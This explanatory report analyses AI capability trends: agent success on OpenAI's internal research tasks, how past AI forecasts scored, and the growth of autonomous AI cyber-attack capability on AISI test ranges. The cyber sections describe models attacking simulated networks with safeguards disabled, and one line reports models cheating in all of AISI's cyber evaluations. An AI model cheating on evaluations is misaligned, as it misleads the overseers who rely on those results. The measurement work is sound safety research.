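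Some of these failures look easier to fix than others. Developers can probably train agents to spend their budgets and to obey a page limit, which these agents also ignored. It is harder to train agents to recognize when a disappointing result reflects bad data and not a bad idea, because finding out may take weeks.

AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two projects are also a very small sample, and the agents ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra. The experiment is good evidence that success on verifiable research tasks did not carry over to open-ended research in mid-2026. It doesn't measure how fast agents are improving at open-ended research, which would take at least one more round with newer models.

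### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI tracks how often its agents succeed at tasks that its researchers want done. According to its September report, an AI classifier reviews the agents' sessions, judges whether each task succeeded and sorts the tasks by how long a person would need. The report left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. In OpenAI's November update, the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. These rates count only tasks that agents completed on their own.

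METR's horizon formula can turn these percentages into rough horizons if each group of tasks is given a single length. The geometric midpoints are 2.83 and 5.66 hours. For March, the natural log odds are −1.21 and −1.90. They fall by 0.69 when the length doubles, so the slope b is 0.69/ln 2, or about 1.0. For October, the same calculation gives 0.66.

| Rough fit to OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
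|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slope b | 1.00 | 0.66 | – |
| 50% horizon | 0.85 hours | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both sides can therefore cite the same data. The 50% horizon on real research tasks doubles every five months, not much more slowly than METR's 3.6 months, but sceptics can reply that the length of task an agent completes reliably has hardly changed since March. The two horizons diverge because the agents improved most on long tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. On 15-minute tasks, the fitted success rate rises only from 77% to 81%.

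The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% figures. The fit has two unknowns and only two success rates to determine them, so no data are left to test it. The 16-minute estimate is also far below the two-hour minimum length of the tasks used. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would be almost the same, at 2.3 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. At 38%, the 80% horizon would be under seven minutes. A better result on long tasks would therefore shorten the 80% horizon, which is a strong reason not to rely on this extrapolation alone.

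Data on shorter tasks provide a better check. Naam used OpenAI's monthly success rates by task length to estimate the company's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, the same as the rough fit. He first raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Without that adjustment the horizon is shorter, so agents seem to fail on short tasks slightly more often than the results for the two longer groups suggest. He also found the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. The shorter tasks therefore support the sceptics' reading at 80%, though not the exact doubling time of 19 months.

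If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With October's slope, an adjustment like Naam's that removed the impossible requests would make the 80% horizon nearly three times as long. A task counts as failed whether the agent was unreliable or the request was unclear, but only the agent's failures limit what AI can do.

Success also depends on the kind of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that required code for running finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports average success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single time horizon doesn't show these differences, and the parts that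 agents still do badly limit how fast a whole project can advance.

However, an AI agent can be useful even if it can't complete a task without help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, but an agent that needs one correction in six hours can still save most of a day. OpenAI also noticed that fewer researchers were coming to the sessions where colleagues helped them with technical problems, and one team had stopped holding them. This is modest evidence, but it is based on what people did rather than on their estimates of their own speed, which the developers in METR's 2025 trial got wrong. Infobae reported that researchers at Anthropic, which is improving its models almost twice as fast as before, also use AI mainly as an assistant and not as a replacement.

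### How large is the gap?

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam uses it to calculate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on real tasks inside Google. He compares both companies' figures with the horizons implied by their models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which are about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). Google's data cover only one period, so they support his claim about the size of the gap but not his claim that it is widening.

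The comparison depends on converting index points to hours, which is unreliable for individual models. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, a gap less than half as large as the one Naam reports. However, OpenAI's October models were newer than Mythos Preview and probably had longer horizons.

Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI base their task times on different kinds of workers. METR's times are for people new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the company's systems, multiplying by 5 to 18 converts its 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 1.3 to 4.8 hours on METR's scale, and its 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 11 to 40 hours. The upper ends are close to METR's results. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold, which would reduce his 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold. But if OpenAI's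 classifier estimates times for an ordinary skilled programmer, the correction is smaller and most of the gap remains.

How long real work would take to reach the present benchmark level depends on how fast the real-work horizon grows. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon for work inside OpenAI would reach that level in about 18 months. At the rough fit's 19 months per doubling for 80% success, it would take almost eight years. The slower estimate matters more for jobs that require higher reliability, but its 19-month doubling time is the least certain number in the comparison.

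### When researchers hand over different tasks

The tasks that OpenAI's researchers give their agents change from month to month. By September, OpenAI had found that the researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. The company warns that such changes affect the success rates, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

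If tasks become harder within each length group, the figures understate progress. Suppose that in March all two-to-four-hour tasks were routine and agents completed 23% of them. By October, 40% of them are harder tasks that nobody would have delegated before. If agents then complete 60% of the routine tasks and 25% of the hard ones, the overall rate is 46%, as OpenAI reported. The overall rate has risen by 23 points, but success on routine tasks has risen by 37.

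A change in the mix of tasks can also make progress look faster than it is. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers made much more use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports success rates of 72% on technical questions and 79% on monitoring. Suppose the success rate on all tasks other than monitoring averages 35%. If monitoring grows from a tenth of all tasks to three tenths, the overall success rate rises from 39% to 48% without any improvement in the models. The rate can also rise as researchers learn which requests suit an agent and how to phrase them.

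The volume of use may also matter. The same article reports that agents' working time had risen elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days for every day a researcher works, and that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. When an attempt takes little effort to start, it makes sense to try tasks that will probably fail. Agents can then do a lot of useful work despite a low success rate, as long as failures are easy to spot. TechRadar notes that failures are not always easy to spot, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

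A company could separate the effect of better models from the effect of changing requests by keeping a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in one month and giving them to each later model with the same instructions and tools. People who did not know which model had done the work would then judge whether it was usable. This test would cost more than running a classifier on old sessions, but it would show directly whether the horizon on real work is falling further behind METR's.

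## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Since 2021, enough AI forecasts have reached their target dates to give some evidence of how far to trust extrapolations. Most forecasts of test scores were too low, while forecasts of AI's effects on the world have a more mixed record.

### How to score a forecast

To be scored fairly, forecasters have to state a quantity, a date and an interval before anyone knows the result, because a vague prediction, such as that AI will get much better at coding, can hardly fail. A forecaster could instead give a 60% chance that METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 will be between 15 and 40 hours. If a forecaster makes many such predictions, about 60% of the intervals should contain the result. A much lower share means the forecaster was overconfident, and if the results keep falling on the same side of the intervals, the forecaster is also biased.

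For a quantity that grows exponentially, the miss should be in doublings:

miss = log₂(result / forecast)

If the forecast is 10 minutes and the actual horizon is 20 minutes, the forecast is off by one doubling. A forecast of 10 hours is also off by one doubling if the result is 20 hours, though the gap in time is 60 times as large. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time shows how early or late the result came.

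METR's first trend line, which had a doubling time of 207 days, underestimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. That is 1.67 doublings, so the trend implied a horizon of about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, which is 1.9 doublings higher.

The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, lies entirely above the forecast, so the forecast could have been too low by 0.7 to 4.4 doublings. The forecast was also uncertain, because METR's interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days, but even a 166-day doubling time gives only 4.2 hours. The old trend would have been about right only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its interval and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom.

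A better forecast was available at the time. METR had estimated a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models, though its researchers had little confidence in that figure. Extrapolating from it gives 5.4 hours, which misses by 1.2 doublings.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made the 15-to-40-hour forecast on 14 January 2026, with a median of 24 hours. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the figure by about a quarter of a doubling because growth might have sped up.

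She gave up the forecast on 5 March. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR's suite had 19 software tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. With ten months to go, she no longer thought it plausible that agents in December would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that they would reach that failure rate only on tasks longer than 100 hours.

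The year isn't over, so her forecasts can only be scored provisionally. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September, already at the top of her January range. If the horizon doubles every 110 days, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December. Her January median would then be too low by 1.8 doublings, and her March guess too high by about a quarter of a doubling. Both numbers are rough because the test suite changed, but she was right to revise her forecast upwards.

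### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. It compares their answers with those of the public and of "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open.

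Most of these forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach about three hours by the end of 2026. It got there in April (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That was eight months early, or about two doublings at the recent pace. Todd, who is on the panel, had predicted six hours.

The panel's later answers may also prove too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. If Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was four hours in April 2026, one more doubling would reach eight hours.

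### Underestimates in mathematics

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics, and they began before the recent acceleration. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50% that month. In terms of odds, the forecast was too low by nearly three doublings.

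In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about a range of future events. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One such surprise proves little, because unlikely events do sometimes happen.

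Other forecasts appear to have underestimated progress in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. An OpenAI model appears to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also forecast a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September.

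He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth of 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, so he underestimated how quickly a score could climb from a low starting point.

### A survey about 2025

A survey by the AI Digest gives a broader sample of forecasts, from 421 people who answered the same questions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table shows how many doublings separated each forecast from the result, with percentages converted to odds. A plus sign means the forecast was too low.

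| Quantity | At the time | Forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (before Tier 4) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.8 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +0.9 |
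| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | −1.7 |

FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified each have two starting scores, one from before OpenAI announced its o3 model and one from after. Some respondents still used the lower scores.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated figure. The three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Even tripling that, the top of the growth range many respondents used, gives $19.2 billion, which is still 0.7 doublings too low.

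These respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half did no better on the 2025 questions than the rest, so people's views of the distant future seem to be a poor guide to how well they predict the next year.

### AI 2027 and its grade

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of recent years, is a story that describes month by month how a fictional company automates its own research and builds superhuman AI during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since clarified that 2027 was the single most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later, though readers often took 2027 for the expected date.

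They graded the scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. If a change predicted to take two months took six, the pace was one third of the prediction. OpenAI's valuation grew at about that pace. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress in 2025, averaged over categories, ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the progress predicted for the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would take 32 months, which moves the scenario's decisive period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%.

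This average depends on what goes into it. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75% for 2025, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far behind the forecast of 85%.

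The weakest grade was for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. This grade matters because the scenario's acceleration comes from that speed-up, while higher grades for benchmarks and data centres raise the average. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, a co-author of the scenario replied that the grade was low mainly because the estimate of uplift at the start had been revised down, and much less because uplift grew slowly afterwards. The AI Futures Project says it made its original estimate before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

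### Forecasts that ran too high

Some forecasts that overestimated progress were much cruder. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and the commentator Aidan McLau gave 60% odds that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem that year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk's prediction as mostly false and McLau's as false. One of OpenAI's reasoning models seems to have solved a Millennium problem nine months after McLau's deadline.

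*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, counts one hit among five settled forecasts. The misses include predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% hit rate does not describe forecasters in general. Several of the misses were more early than wrong. For example, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new production code by August 2026. Todd suggests assuming that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take between six and 18.

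Forecast dates for general AI have moved both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, went from 50 years ahead to about five as of 2025, which would mean around 2030. By July 2026 the site's median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. AI 2027 also lengthened its timelines during 2025. Someone who followed either source only during 2025 would have concluded that AI was falling behind expectations, while METR's horizons were exceeding their trend.

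### Trend lines against judgment

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a best guess that extending quantitative trends has a better record than intuition alone. That guess comes from people who build such models, but the results above tend to support it. In the 2025 survey, some respondents who underestimated progress on Cybench had judged the test hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. The worst errors, on the Olympiad and the Millennium problems, came from judgments about what would be difficult for AI, and there was no obvious trend to extend.

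Trend lines became inaccurate when the growth rate changed. METR's line, which doubled every 207 days, was off by almost two doublings within a year, and Cotra's adjustment to it went in the right direction but was too small. Forecasters could choose between the old rate and the new one only by judging what caused the change. A fairer comparison between trend lines and experts would fix the line in advance and ask experts to forecast the same quantity on the same day, but few of the forecasts above included one.

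Counting each underestimate as a separate failure also exaggerates how biased forecasters are, because most of the forecasts date from 2024 to early 2026 and the same acceleration made many of them too low. If growth slowed in 2027, forecasts that had been raised to correct for these underestimates would all be too high.

### Too low on tests, too high on effects?

A common view is that forecasters underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimate its effects on the world. A 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, fits this view well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the forecast's accuracy, though the newsletter's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote AI 2027. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda, which did not happen. Public concern in the 2025 survey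 fits the same pattern, as does Naam's finding that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than AI 2027 had implied.

Revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, they passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 projected only $38 billion for its leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most panel members also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. By contrast, two separate groups of forecasters overestimated scores on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

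The errors may depend more on who has to act. Companies can buy AI services within weeks of a new release, and revenue then rises with capability. Public opinion, employment and the organisation of work depend on many people, who change slowly. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, so not everyone overestimates these effects.

### The forecasts of November 2026

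The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has revised its dates repeatedly this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group now assumed that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly but added new methods, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

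METR's study of Anthropic then changed the forecasts within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

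Their key estimate is that AI currently speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. This figure follows from METR's estimates that the company's pace has about doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The group then used several methods to estimate a date from this figure.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
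| Extending the trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it would be from five independent results, because the methods draw on the same few months at one company, and the last relies on the staff reports that METR considers very weak evidence. The earliest date comes from running the model under many different sets of assumptions and keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 speed-up. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model, so the date depends on a small group of unusually fast runs. Keeping only the runs that also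 had a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the predicted dates later.

A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault mainly in their model and reached no firm conclusion. If Ord is right that Anthropic's underlying trend is only 1.4 times as steep as before, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up of 1.3 instead of 1.7. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the redacted study. Cotra herself says the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

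Other forecasters still disagree widely. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median date of 2050 for general AI if it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039. The two milestones differ, but that alone hardly explains a gap of more than two decades.

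Scoring the November forecasts will be difficult even after 2027, because the milestone depends on what a company would prefer in a hypothetical choice, which outsiders can't observe. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which gave Anthropic's own forecast about a 6% chance, asked the company for a more precise definition and for intermediate predictions that people could check. The November dates also assume that no one deliberately slows development by much, but the same post urges companies to slow down, and if they did, nobody would find out whether the forecasts had been right.

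## How fast AI's cyber capabilities have grown

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023. It uses time horizons much as METR does. Computers can usually check the results of cyber tasks, so AI may progress faster on them than on work that depends on judgment.

### How AISI measures a cyber horizon

AISI bases its horizons on a "narrow suite" of 96 self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. The easiest require a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest call for ten or more years of experience. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for historical comparisons are in the hardest group, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

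AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time, called its 80% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The tasks leave out much of what a real attack requires, such as planning across many computers, so the 16-minute figure does not apply to an attacker's work in general.

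AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has few measured times for the six tasks that take eight hours or more. Errors in the times for long tasks could distort the growth rate, as they could with METR's suite.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens every horizon and keeps the suite useful for longer, but AISI's November 2025 growth estimate was the same at both levels.

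AISI also stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, which lowers the measured horizons, especially those of the newest models. AISI keeps the cap because a fixed limit makes old and new models comparable, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

### Two estimates and two outliers

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every eight months. By then, models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks, which require one to three years' experience, up from under 10% two years earlier, Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

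In April, British ministers gave businesses a doubling time of roughly four months, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. That implies eightfold growth a year, compared with 5.9-fold for a doubling time of 4.7 months.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, independently applied METR's method to cybersecurity with the help of ten professional security experts. The table compares its results with AISI's. The Lyptus results are taken from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

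| Estimate | Period | Success level | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| AISI, November 2025 | – | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

The two groups used different tasks, success levels and starting dates, so the gap between their doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months means little. Both found that growth has been faster recently. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's 80% time horizons for software tasks.

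Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded AISI's trend. Even with the token cap, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how much further their abilities extended. In May it cautioned that the two results could be an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

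The jump is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, because two companies made it in the same month. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics of the excitement about Mythos Preview point to GPT-5.5, which equals it on a range of cyber benchmarks. But both companies could have made the same one-time gain.

As of late November 2026, AISI's posts included no newer doubling time. In July, AISI had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which could inflate some scores.

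### Why more tokens raise the score

An agent uses tokens for every command it writes and every result it reads, so longer tasks use more of its token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an attempt that is cut off counts as a failure even if the agent was close to a solution.

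Extra tokens also let an agent check its work and try another approach if it finds a mistake. Until late 2025 the extra tokens rarely helped, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from errors. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget.

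Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases AISI's estimate of frontier models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. At 4.7 months per doubling, that sevenfold increase equals 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since no task in the suite is that long. If tokens were the only obstacle, a cap 20 times as high should make the horizon roughly 20 times as long, not seven, so models must also be failing for other reasons.

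The token cap also affects the growth rate, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released in the year before AISI's mid-2026 analysis, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, or 17-fold growth a year. This conversion is rough because the 4.7-month figure is based on a longer period.

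The capped trend is the right measure of what models can do with a small, fixed amount of computing. For an attacker who can spend more, it understates both the current horizon and its growth. The extra cost per attempt is modest, since AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit averaged about $10 and all cost less than $60. Many attempts against many targets would cost far more.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) consider even the high-budget results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* a lower bound, because they used simple, general techniques. However, their cyber tests gave models an advantage by showing whether they had completed the task, and so whether to keep trying. More tokens help less where an agent can't check its own work. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

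### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, and no model finished with a budget below 30 million, so every model would have failed under the cap AISI uses for its horizons.

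Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps of the attack on average. BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to tell whether one version of Mythos Preview is better than the other. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap of three or more completions about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no model, including the earlier version, had completed it before.

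In a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of completed attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a completion rate of 30% would require 96.3% success on each step, and 60% would require 98.4%. The steps are not equally hard, however, and AISI's results do not show whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

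By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had come close to completing all 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The range therefore had little room left to measure stronger models.

The results could be completely different on defended networks. These ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. In a defended network, the trial and error that extra tokens allow could expose the attacker. The ranges also contained vulnerabilities that AISI's designers had arranged into a route to the goal. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access.

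### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI rates the cyber capabilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level if it can develop working attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. In December 2025 OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach that level, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience*.

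OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges, a common kind of security exercise, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models’ Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers*. The odds of success doubled about three times in three months, although the later model is a specialised coding version.

On 3 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical". A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Mathrubhumi. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, has the same rating.

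OpenAI went from preparing for High to declaring Critical in less than nine months. These dates can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because nobody has measured the distance between the levels and OpenAI makes the ratings itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some outside support for the September rating. It reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software.

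### The hardened range of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The table takes its run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and its times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

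| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These results show more than an isolated jump in April. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. This supports the case for continued fast progress, but it doesn't give a doubling time. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been close to succeeding, and if so, a modest improvement was enough to go from no successes to success in every completed run. AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, but that is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

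The token budget mattered here as well. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the cap behind AISI's cyber horizons.

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a real company. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no security team or AI system responded to its alarms. One of Windows' built-in protections was off, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

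AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. Users of the public version face refusals. *Path to Astra* reports that when OpenAI tested attempts to get around them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

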